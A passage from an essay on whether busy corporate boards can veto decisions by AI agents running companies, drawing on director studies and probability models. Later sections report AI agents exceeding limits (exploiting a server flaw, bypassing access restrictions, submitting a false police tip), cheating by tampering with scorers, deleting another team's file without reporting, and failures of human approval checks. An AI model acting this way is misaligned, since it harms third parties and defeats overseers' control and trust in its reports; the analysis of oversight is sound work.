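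An AI agent that manages a company may not avoid effort as a human manager who prefers a quiet life would. If so, a distracted board would lead to less harm from idle management. This is an inference about AI, and the agent's actions could still be good or bad.

### When extra seats help

Young companies seem to gain the most from busy directors, perhaps because they need introductions and experience more than another person to check the accounts. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013) found that busy directors can raise a young company's value through advice, even though they may monitor less well, while large, established companies are more likely to be worse off. Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao (2017) studied companies outside the US and found busy boards around the world, more often in some national cultures than in others. Their results also suggest that young companies benefit most.

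But young companies can also lose more when a helpful director is distracted. Falato and colleagues found that share prices fell further at younger companies after a death increased a director's workload. So a busy director may be a good appointment for a young company but still become less useful with each further seat.

Experience from other boards may also help in an emergency. *Board characteristics and firm resilience* found that when a disruptive event hit a single company, its share price fell less if its directors were busy, but this did not hold for shocks to a whole industry. The paper attributes the result to the directors' talent and good advice. It does not separate the effect of talent from the effect of holding many seats as clearly as the studies of deaths and mergers do.

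Ljungqvist and Raff (2017), in *Busy Directors*, offer a more general explanation of when extra seats help. In their model, a busy director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and a colleague sits only on B's. Each board must choose an action without knowing the company's true condition, and monitoring raises the chance of finding out. Trouble at A then makes the busy director monitor A more closely. For each unit of extra effort at A, effort at B changes by

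$$\Delta m_{\text{busy}} = \frac{S}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad \Delta m_{\text{colleague}} = \gamma\,\frac{S}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $S$ is the value at B of what the director learns at A, minus the strain on the director's time. $S$ is positive if the companies have enough in common. $\gamma$ describes how directors react to each other. When $\gamma$ is positive, one director's effort encourages the other's, perhaps because nobody wants to look lazy. When $\gamma$ is negative, each director does less when the other does more, and vice versa.

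For example, if $S$ is −0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the busy director cuts their effort at B by 0.4 and the colleague cuts theirs by 0.2. If $\gamma$ is −0.5 instead, the colleague adds 0.2, and company B could end up better monitored than before if the colleague is more than twice as good at monitoring. If $S$ is +0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, both directors work harder at B because of the trouble at A.

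Ljungqvist and Raff tested the model using the closure of 43 stockbrokers' research departments between 2000 and 2008. Thousands of companies lost an analyst who had followed them, for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. Their directors responded by attending more meetings, presumably to make up for the lost scrutiny. The chance that one of these directors attended at least 75% of meetings at another company rose by 0.65 percentage points if the two companies' earnings tended to move together, and fell by 0.86 points if the earnings were unrelated.

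These changes are small, but each can represent a lot of missed work. Directors who met the 75% standard attended 99% of their meetings on average, while those who failed it attended about 63%, missing around six meetings a year. Share prices at the second company also moved as the model predicts, rising when the companies were related and falling when they were not. Similarly, Daniliuc and colleagues found that companies gained more when the seat a director lost was in a different industry.

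Ljungqvist and Raff measured links between industries and earnings, so their results do not show whether sharing management software would have a similar effect. Most directors in their sample held seats at companies with little in common, so the average effect of being busier elsewhere was negative, though only marginally significant.

Colleagues usually monitored less when the busy director did, but they made up for the missing effort when the company was in crisis. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, Ljungqvist and Raff suggest that a gap in monitoring is especially harmful to directors at such times. The colleagues' response in a crisis is reassuring for a veto over sudden, visible failures, but less so for one over an AI agent that goes wrong gradually, because colleagues may see no crisis to respond to.

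### Which parts of the job suffer

Anna Bergman Brown, Jing Dai and Emanuel Zur separated monitoring from advice most directly. Their study, described in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), follows directors who lost a seat through a merger, as Hauser's does. They measured monitoring by the quality of financial reporting, and advice by how well the company handled investment and strategy. On average, both improved at the directors' remaining companies.

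Directors' advice improved most when the board on which they lost a seat had few connections to other companies. When that board was very well connected, their advice did not improve and sometimes got worse, because they had lost a source of information and contacts. Connections made no significant difference to monitoring, which depended mainly on how busy the director was. Companies also gained less when the director who lost a seat was a chief executive or finance chief elsewhere, perhaps because these directors spent the freed time on their main job.

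Other studies also find the clearest damage in work that involves checking. Masulis and Zhang found that accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee. Distraction had no significant effect on the company's value when it affected outside directors with business or family ties to the company, who can advise but can't credibly act as independent monitors. Distraction did more damage when the directors had joined before the current chief executive took over and therefore owed that person less.

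Formal participation suffers less when directors hold many seats, but it is a crude measure of monitoring. Ferris and colleagues judged committee work by membership and attendance, which weakens their evidence, though their result on fraud lawsuits does not depend on either measure.

A count of seats also doesn't measure how demanding each one is. In *The Effect of Board Leadership Roles and Committee Responsibilities on Governance Effectiveness*, Gai and Cheng studied the audit, pay and nomination committees of more than 3,000 US boards between 1999 and 2023. Oversight tended to be weaker where directors held more leadership roles, such as board chair, and more committee posts across their boards, but stronger where they served on a wider mix of committees.

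*Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?*, a summary in the Journal of Management Studies, also reports that sitting on the same kind of committee at several companies was associated with weaker results. This is somewhat at odds with Ljungqvist and Raff, since an audit specialist ought to carry useful knowledge from one audit committee to the next. Gai and Cheng suggest that varied work helps directors divide and prioritize their attention. Their evidence is correlational, so companies that assign varied work may simply be better governed. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about making one director the AI expert on four boards.

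A veto is a form of monitoring, and it relies mostly on the kind of work that suffers when directors are busy. Masulis and Zhang argue that distraction makes it harder for a director to find independent information, so the director depends more on management's account. None of these studies has data on a board refusing or approving a particular proposal, so we can't tell from them how many bad decisions a busy board lets through. The dismissals that Fich and Shivdasani studied come closest, but they are few and more than 30 years old.

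*Busy Boards, Delegated Decision‐Making, and Misreporting* (Ramchandani and Lilge, 2025) presents a theoretical model of a board that has formal authority over a decision partway through a project. A busy board tends to hand the decision to the chief executive, so it keeps the legal power to refuse but gives up the chance to use it. A board with more time tends to keep the decision, which gives the chief executive a reason to misreport results to get the decision they want.

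The model suggests that giving directors more time would protect a veto only if they could also check the reports they receive. Ramchandani and Lilge assume a human chief executive with private preferences and a bonus. An AI agent that had learnt to pursue approval, or a target the board did not share, might have a similar reason to distort its reports, but the model does not show that it would.

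## How often do boards refuse management, and what does a refusal take?

Boards almost never vote down what management proposes. US companies keep their minutes and directors' votes private, so the best evidence comes from Israel, China and South Korea. Human managers ran all the companies in these studies. Many of the companies had a dominant owner, such as the state or a founding family, which may make refusals rarer than elsewhere.

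### What minutes and votes record

In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read a year of complete minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies that the government wholly or half owned. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. Ministers appointed the directors, who mostly earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting.

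The boards voted against the chief executive in 0.9% of decisions and partly against in another 1.5%. In 99% of decisions, they had only one option to accept or reject. But directors asked for more information or a later update on 8% of the items they discussed, and took the initiative on 8.1%, for example by revising the terms of a lease. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal, so a count of refusals leaves out most of the influence these directors had.

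Two of the boards each thought a proposed budget was far too high. One made the chief executive cut it. At the other, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget unchanged.

Some important matters never came to a vote. About 60% of the items were updates that required no decision. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Another chief executive stopped reporting operational figures to the board as they got worse. The directors took many months to agree that the chief executive should go, and the public heard only that the executive had accepted another job. At least two of the four departures in the sample were forced but looked voluntary, so studies that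 rely on public announcements probably miss some dismissals.

Refusals are even rarer at large South Korean companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* counted 2,929 items, of which boards rejected or deferred eight and amended nine after suggestions from outside directors. In most of the eight cases, the company's insiders already agreed with the outside directors. The same newspaper's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless... Responsible Management Still Distant for Major Conglomerates* (2025) reports that boards at the country's large business groups passed 99.62% of items as management had proposed them. Outside directors attended 96% to 98% of meetings, so poor attendance does not explain why refusals are so rare.

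### Who refuses, and what happens to them

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose how individual independent directors vote. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, examines 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Such dissent occurred at about 0.6% of meetings. Only one director dissented in roughly two thirds of cases, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway. If meetings averaged 3.6 proposals, as in a 2004 survey, about one proposal in 5,000 failed after an independent director dissented.

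Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain their results. Younger directors dissented more, and so did lawyers. Chief executives and chairs of other companies dissented least. Directors who shared a university, employer or home region with the company's leaders were also less likely to dissent. The average chance of dissent on these contested proposals was 34%. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors. Chinese directors can serve only two terms at a company, so second-term directors don't risk losing reappointment by dissenting.

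Directors with more seats were more likely to dissent, which complicates the case against busy directors. A one-standard-deviation increase in seats raised the chance of dissent by 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points. A director with other seats may find it easier to risk one, and has a wider reputation to protect. *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards* also argues that directors who are central in the network of connected boards get better information. But the average Chinese director held only 1.7 seats and the regulator allowed no more than five, so the comparison is mostly between directors with one seat and those with two or three. Talent may also explain part of the result, if more able directors both win more seats and dissent more. Directors who are willing to refuse management also have to notice that something is wrong.

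Directors who dissented were less likely to keep their seats at that company. Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors, and that companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters but 55.6% of the others. At other companies, dissenters gained about 0.15 more seats over three years than colleagues from the same board. When regulators later punished a company, having dissented lowered a director's own chance of a penalty from 44% to about 31%.

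Two other studies found worse outcomes for dissenters. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, estimated that dissenters became more likely to leave the market for directors, which cost them more than 10% of their annual income. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?*, found that directors who publicly said no lost seats, even though share prices rose at the other companies they served. Both studies used the formal opinions that independent directors publish, while Jiang and colleagues used individual votes. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers haven't settled whether the market for directors rewards refusal, even within China. Khanna and Ma concluded that a Chinese director needs a public reputation for active monitoring and a private one for being friendly to management.

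Directors also seem to wait until objecting is less risky for them. Ma and Khanna found that 27% of dissent came in the last 60 days before the director or the board chair left, a period that makes up 4% of a director's average tenure. Dissent was also more common after the chair who had appointed the director was gone. Some of this could have another cause, since trouble at a company may lead to both objections and departures. But if directors do wait, a bad decision could stay in effect for years before anyone votes against it.

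Resignation is another way to avoid blame. A later Chinese law raised the fines for directors who fail to detect false accounts. Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that directors then resigned more often, especially from companies with a higher risk of misreporting, and that dissent over financial reports often came before a resignation. A resignation may warn investors, but it removes a vote that could have blocked a management proposal.

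### Why few refusals need not mean a weak veto

Managers who expect a refusal may never submit the proposal. One South Korean outside director told The Asia Business Daily that companies often leave items off the agenda if the board is likely to reject them. The newspaper's *Only 1 Dissent Among 168 Agenda Items* found that the boards of four financial groups had passed everything put to them in 2025. An official at one group replied that directors review items thoroughly in earlier discussions, so a lack of dissent doesn't necessarily mean they simply follow management. That may be true, but managers can also use those discussions to talk directors out of their doubts.

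Suppose managers think of 100 proposals, ten of them bad. The board refuses a share $v$ of the bad proposals it sees. Managers know this and hold back the same share, so $10(1-v)$ bad proposals reach the board. It refuses $10v(1-v)$ and passes $10(1-v)^2$.

| Share of bad proposals the board would refuse | Submitted | Refused | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
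| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weakest and strongest boards refuse equally often, at about the rate found in the Israeli minutes, but the weakest board lets through 81 times as many bad proposals as the strongest.

Some evidence suggests that managers hold back proposals. Jiang and colleagues found that, among directors voting on the same proposal, those in their first term dissented less. The pattern disappeared when they compared different companies. They attribute this to managers bringing fewer doubtful proposals to directors who are ready to object, which leaves those directors with less to refuse. The evidence is indirect because companies also differ in other ways.

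Early drafts of proposals would be better evidence than recorded refusals, because the veto would be working if directors' questions regularly changed or ended proposals before the vote. Researchers could also check whether proposals get worse when directors are suddenly distracted, as they should if fear of the board had been restraining managers. The evidence on takeovers is mixed. Masulis and Zhang found that deals became less profitable, while Wang and Verwijmeren found no decline. The most direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to put a deliberately flawed proposal into the board papers and see whether anyone objects.

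The prospect of a board refusal would deter AI agents that manage a company only if they took it into account when deciding what to propose. An agent that learnt to do so might drop its bad proposals, or it might learn which ones directors fail to notice.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

Once a bad decision reaches the board, someone has to read the papers closely, a reader has to recognise the problem, and a majority has to act. If each of $N$ directors reads closely with probability $r$, independently of the others, then

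$$P(\text{someone reads}) = 1-(1-r)^N$$

With ten directors, the chance that at least one reads closely is 97% at $r = 0.3$ and 65% at $r = 0.1$. So a board can do fairly well even if most of its members skim, but the chance that nobody reads closely is about 12 times as high at $r = 0.1$ as at $r = 0.3$.

A careful reader can still miss the problem. If each reader spots it half the time, the chance that someone spots it is 80% when $r$ is 0.3 and 40% when $r$ is 0.1.

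Stopping the decision then takes six of the ten votes. Even when $r$ is 0.3, the chance that six or more directors have read closely is below 5%, so the one who found the problem usually has to persuade colleagues who have not studied it. In early 2025, an outside director of LG Electronics objected to taking control of Bear Robotics, arguing that the two businesses were a weak fit. The other six directors approved the deal. The objection may have been mistaken, but a director with a correct one would also have had to persuade colleagues.

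Suppose that nine in ten bad decisions reach the board and that a director who spots one persuades a majority half the time. The board then stops 36% of bad decisions when $r$ is 0.3 and 18% when it is 0.1. These numbers are made up, and they assume that each director's reading is independent of the others', which is unlikely.

One reason is **free-riding**. A director who expects a colleague to read the papers has less reason to do so. Suppose close reading costs a director $c$, and having someone catch the problem is worth $b$ to that director. Reading is worthwhile only if nobody else is likely to do it, and the directors settle at the point where

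$$(1-r)^{N-1} = \frac{c}{b}$$

If $c$ is half of $b$, increasing a board from three directors to ten lowers the chance that any given director reads from 29% to 7%, and the chance that at least one does from 65% to 54%. Real boards may not behave this way, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that larger boards asked for information more often and agreed with the chief executive less. Directors can also free-ride on a colleague's vote. Jiang and colleagues found that if one independent director had dissented, regulators tended to go easier on the others too, although this result was statistically weaker. A director who stayed silent could therefore gain some protection from a colleague's dissent without angering management.

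With a shared summary, all ten directors can read carefully and still miss the same problem. If the summary omits the problem 40% of the time, the chance that at least one director reads closely and can see it falls from 97% to 58%. More reading can't raise that chance above 60% unless someone looks beyond the summary. The Israeli directors whose chief executive stopped reporting bad figures were in roughly this position.

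**Overlapping busy periods** also matter, since many companies close their accounts in the same month. Suppose each of ten directors reads a given set of board papers with probability 0.4 for three quarters of the year and not at all in the remaining quarter. The average is still 0.3, but if everyone has the same busy quarter, the chance that at least one director reads the papers drops from 97% to 75%. A board of ten directors who each have four seats may therefore be safer if their other companies are busy at different times.

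### Refusals that did not hold

A majority vote does not guarantee that a refusal will last. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman was one of six directors. Another, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, was not at the meeting and quit the same day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a timeline of what followed the dismissal.

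Investors and employees immediately pressed the board to reverse the decision. On 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Two days later, Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who decided on his dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

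The four OpenAI directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman over what they saw as a serious problem. Whether or not they were right, they failed because they could not run the company without the people who opposed them, and Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. A board that switched off the AI agents running its company could face a similar problem if no one else knew how to run it. But agents can't leave for another employer, so a board with a replacement ready might find its refusal easier to maintain than OpenAI's directors did.

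OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and could put the company's mission ahead of its investors' profits. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls such people "guardians". Critics usually say guardians will do too little to protect the mission, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter agree this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't remove them, and no pay scheme can reliably reward them for serving a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity.

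Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The refusal led to boycotts and lawsuits, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and investors were harmed as Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, contrary to what the directors wanted, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

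Fried and Reiter see the same double failure at OpenAI, where the dismissal nearly wiped out investors and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. But their evidence comes from only two companies, and Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. In the Ben & Jerry's case, *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames the parent company's unchecked power over its subsidiary, which would mean the directors' veto was too weak.

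The AI company Anthropic also has guardians, but a large enough majority of its stockholders can remove them. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". It limits the harm guardians can do to investors, but also makes them more likely to give way. This trade-off may soon matter to more people. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

Shareholders can replace most outside directors, so these directors are probably less at risk of doing too much than guardians are. A busy director seems more likely to do too little, since refusing brings conflict and extra meetings. But a board that refused more often could also block good decisions. If ten of 1,000 decisions are bad, and the board stops eight of those but also wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones, it blocks about 20 good decisions. This is worthwhile only if a bad decision does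 more than about two and a half times as much harm as wrongly refusing a good one.

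## What changes when the decisions come from AI agents?

AI agents can make more decisions than human managers, and faster, and people tend to check a machine's output less closely as they get used to it. These changes affect different steps of a veto, from whether a decision reaches the directors to whether they refuse it in time. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from AI companies' reports on their own systems.

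### More decisions than directors can read

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 consequential actions a quarter, such as an order, a price change or a dismissal. Five shops like the one Luna runs in San Francisco would produce about that many decisions at two dozen a day each, though most would be small. At one minute per action, a director would need 167 hours to read them all. A director with 60 hours a quarter, close to the 250 hours a year that Yermack assumed, could read 36% of them. One who splits those hours evenly across four boards could read 9%.

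Both figures are high estimates because they leave no time for meetings and allow only a minute per decision. A minute is often enough to see what an agent did, but not to judge whether it was wise. At five minutes per decision, the shares fall to 7% and 2%.

Directors could divide the reading. If agents take 10,000 actions a quarter and each takes a minute to read, ten directors with 60 hours each have more than three times the hours they need. Ten busy directors with 15 hours each have enough time for 90% of the actions. However, only one director would see each action and would then have to persuade the others. A company can also add agents much more easily than directors. At 100,000 actions a quarter, the board with 60 hours per director could read 36% of them, and the busy board could read 9%.

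A director can find a recurring fault without reading every action. In 15 hours, a director can read 900 actions, and if 1% of all actions share a fault, about nine of those 900 will have it. Volume is a bigger problem when the harm comes from a single action, because that action is probably one that nobody read.

### Faster than the board meets

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken several kinds of action it had not intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

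In one case, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

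A board that meets quarterly would have been about as slow. When something goes wrong at a random moment, the next quarterly meeting is 46 days away on average. Agents that take 10,000 actions a quarter would take about 5,000 more before that meeting, and about 7,900 in 72 days. Anthropic's staff had a large advantage over outside directors because they had built the model, but they were not reading everything it did. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of test transcripts.

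The police tip also exposed a weakness in relying on a list of restricted actions. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. ABC News reported that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A board that lists which of an agent's actions need its approval could leave a similar gap, and an agent that acts thousands of times a quarter is likely to come across it.

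*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This resembles a board's reserve power to stop a system. It worked, and Anthropic could act quickly, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

When decisions come faster than that, software has to block the unacceptable ones. After earlier incidents, Anthropic built a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) for its riskier tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A board could approve the rules for a system like this, but its veto would then apply mostly to the rules rather than to individual decisions.

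A board could also slow the agents down. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from, faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Such a pause would be expensive for a company with customers, especially if its competitors kept going.

### Boards were already short of time

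Boards already had too much to do before AI agents arrived. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) draws on data about how much US boards meet and interviews with directors about how they cope. Regulators, courts and investors have given boards more to oversee, including cybersecurity, climate risk and now AI. But S&P 500 boards have averaged just under 11 members for decades, and they meet slightly less often than they did 20 years ago.

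One possible explanation is that the extra work has moved to committees. Shapira and colleagues checked this at the 24 largest S&P 500 companies and found that the average number of board and committee meetings fell from about 38 in 2015 to about 35 in 2023. Amazon and Lockheed Martin each gave a committee responsibility for environmental and social issues, but both committees still meet four times a year. Only 14.9% of S&P 500 companies have a technology committee.

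Shapira and colleagues distinguish between two problems. One is **information overload**, which affects each director. They cite a survey by Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers and so has some interest in the result. The survey found that a director of a large company receives around 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or about 18 to 24 seconds a page. In 2024, 57% of directors struggled to find the key messages in their papers, up from 50% a year earlier, and 42% thought that managers were not open enough about bad news.

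**Agenda overload** affects the board as a group. Even if every director has read everything, the board can discuss only a few matters in a meeting. One director told the researchers about having ten issues, choosing the top three, and either dropping the other seven or handling them informally. Some directors said they now talk more between meetings, but boards don't make decisions in those conversations or keep minutes of them.

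AI agents would make both problems worse, and fewer seats per director would help mainly with the first. Suppose a board meets for ten hours a quarter and spends 15 minutes on each agent decision it discusses. Even if it did nothing else, it could discuss only 40 of the 10,000 decisions. That number would be the same whether its members held one seat or four, unless those with fewer seats agreed to meet more often.

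Shapira and colleagues also think boards choose agenda items badly. Directors include some items mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits and criticism. The paper calls this "defensive agenda-setting". Several institutional investors have promised to vote against directors who neglect AI risks, so boards will probably make time for AI in meetings. They could easily spend that time on a presentation about AI policy and have none left to review what the agents did last month.

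Adding an AI specialist to the board could help the directors understand the agents. But Shapira and colleagues warn of "authority bias", where overloaded directors defer to whichever colleague seems to know most about the subject. On a board of ten, one person might then be the only one exercising the veto. If that person is also the AI specialist on three other boards, they can give this company only a quarter of their attention.

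*AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East. Eight in ten said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations changed their AI policy in response. The survey doesn't separate boards from top management, so we can't tell how many incidents outside directors saw.

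### Do people look before they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with no aid. Some also followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

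People also miss things because they rarely occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading an agent's purchase orders is a different task, but the result suggests that directors might become worse at spotting bad decisions as the agents make fewer of them.

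Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists X-ray images with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80% and 20% correctly. Most outside directors would be closer to the least experienced radiologists when they judge an AI agent's work.

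In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Green also argued that the requirement makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and lets its makers and users shift the blame for errors to the person overseeing it. Green would instead make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight. A board could ask management for the same evidence before agreeing to oversee AI agents, so that directors don't lend their names to decisions they can't realistically check.

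The closest data on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeated approvals lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported earlier in 2026 that users approved 93% of the requests. By August, the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber also reported that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

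Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Boards approve an even larger share of what human managers propose, and that figure is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic also ran a more direct test, showing people dangerous commands to see whether they would stop them. No one has run such a test on boards. According to the developer site Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

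Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with automated checks in its own product, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also had less at stake than a director who could face a lawsuit. Even so, a reviewer who misses six in seven dangerous commands is a weak safeguard. The decline during a session matters for busy directors, because someone who approves agents' requests for four companies may reach 50 requests in a quarter of the time it would take with one company. AI tools could perhaps do this checking for directors, but the directors would then depend on another AI system.

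Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, about 13 times the rate for single commands. Some of those users had probably changed their minds, but people do seem to read more closely when they see the whole plan before work starts. That would be a reason for a board to vote on an agent's plan for the quarter rather than approve its actions one at a time.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study that found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. This may be better oversight than clicking through every request. But these users are at the computer while the agent works, whereas an outside director is away from the company for most of the year.

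### How much the choice of model matters

How often a board needs to refuse depends heavily on which model the agents run on. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

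Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table's Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column uses a made-up number, assuming that 100 of a company's 10,000 actions each quarter give the agent a similar opportunity to cheat.

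| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Cheats per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 19 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 63 |

A director who goes from one board seat to four can read a quarter as many of an agent's actions, while replacing the best model in the table with the worst multiplies the rate of cheating by almost 80. If these rates carry over even roughly to business decisions, a board could protect its company more by asking which model the agents use than by limiting its members' seats. It would have to keep asking, because a supplier that switched models could change the risk between two board meetings. Gray Swan's reports on the two Gemini 4 models in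 the table appeared six days apart in November, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other.

The test measures only cheating. An agent that never cheats can still make an honest mistake, such as buying a bad company, and a board would need its veto for that too.

### Would competing boards give up the veto themselves?

Boards might also choose to use their veto less, and in an online discussion in 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could lead them to do so. In Critch's scenario, a company has an automated chief executive that largely does what the board wants. At first, the board meets with it regularly to correct its course. Then the board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its competitors, and tells the automated chief executive to go ahead without meeting. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes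 less closely, but the board accepts this. All the boards wish the others would stop, but they can't agree to slow down together, and antitrust law makes such agreements harder.

The table illustrates the argument with made-up profits. Each cell gives the annual profit, in millions of dollars, of a company that faces one rival.

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps check-ins** | 10 | 5 |
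| **Company drops check-ins** | 12 | 7 |

The company earns $2 million more if it drops the check-ins, whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore drop them, and each earns $7 million instead of the $10 million it could have earned.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, objected that Critch was describing badly misaligned systems and treating them as nearly aligned ones. In his view, a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. A well-aligned chief executive would notice that the shareholders were losing out and tell the board. With well-aligned agents, the $7 million in the table would be closer to $10 million, because the agents would serve the owners well without supervision. Competition would then do little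 harm, and the best remedy would be to fix the systems.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that each board would knowingly accept a little less of it to keep up. Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how hard a check-in is. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system was probably close to what the board wanted, and Critch's account is plausible. Christiano's account fits better if a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

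Even the easy version would be a lot of work for outside directors. Spending two days on check-ins before each of eight meetings would take 16 days a year. That fits within the 20 to 40 days that most directors in Egon Zehnder's survey gave for one seat, but leaves little time for other board work. A director with four seats would need 64 days. Dropping the check-ins would free all of that time without reducing the director's fees. Critch's argument relies only on competition between companies, but directors' private incentives would push in the same direction even at a company with no rivals.

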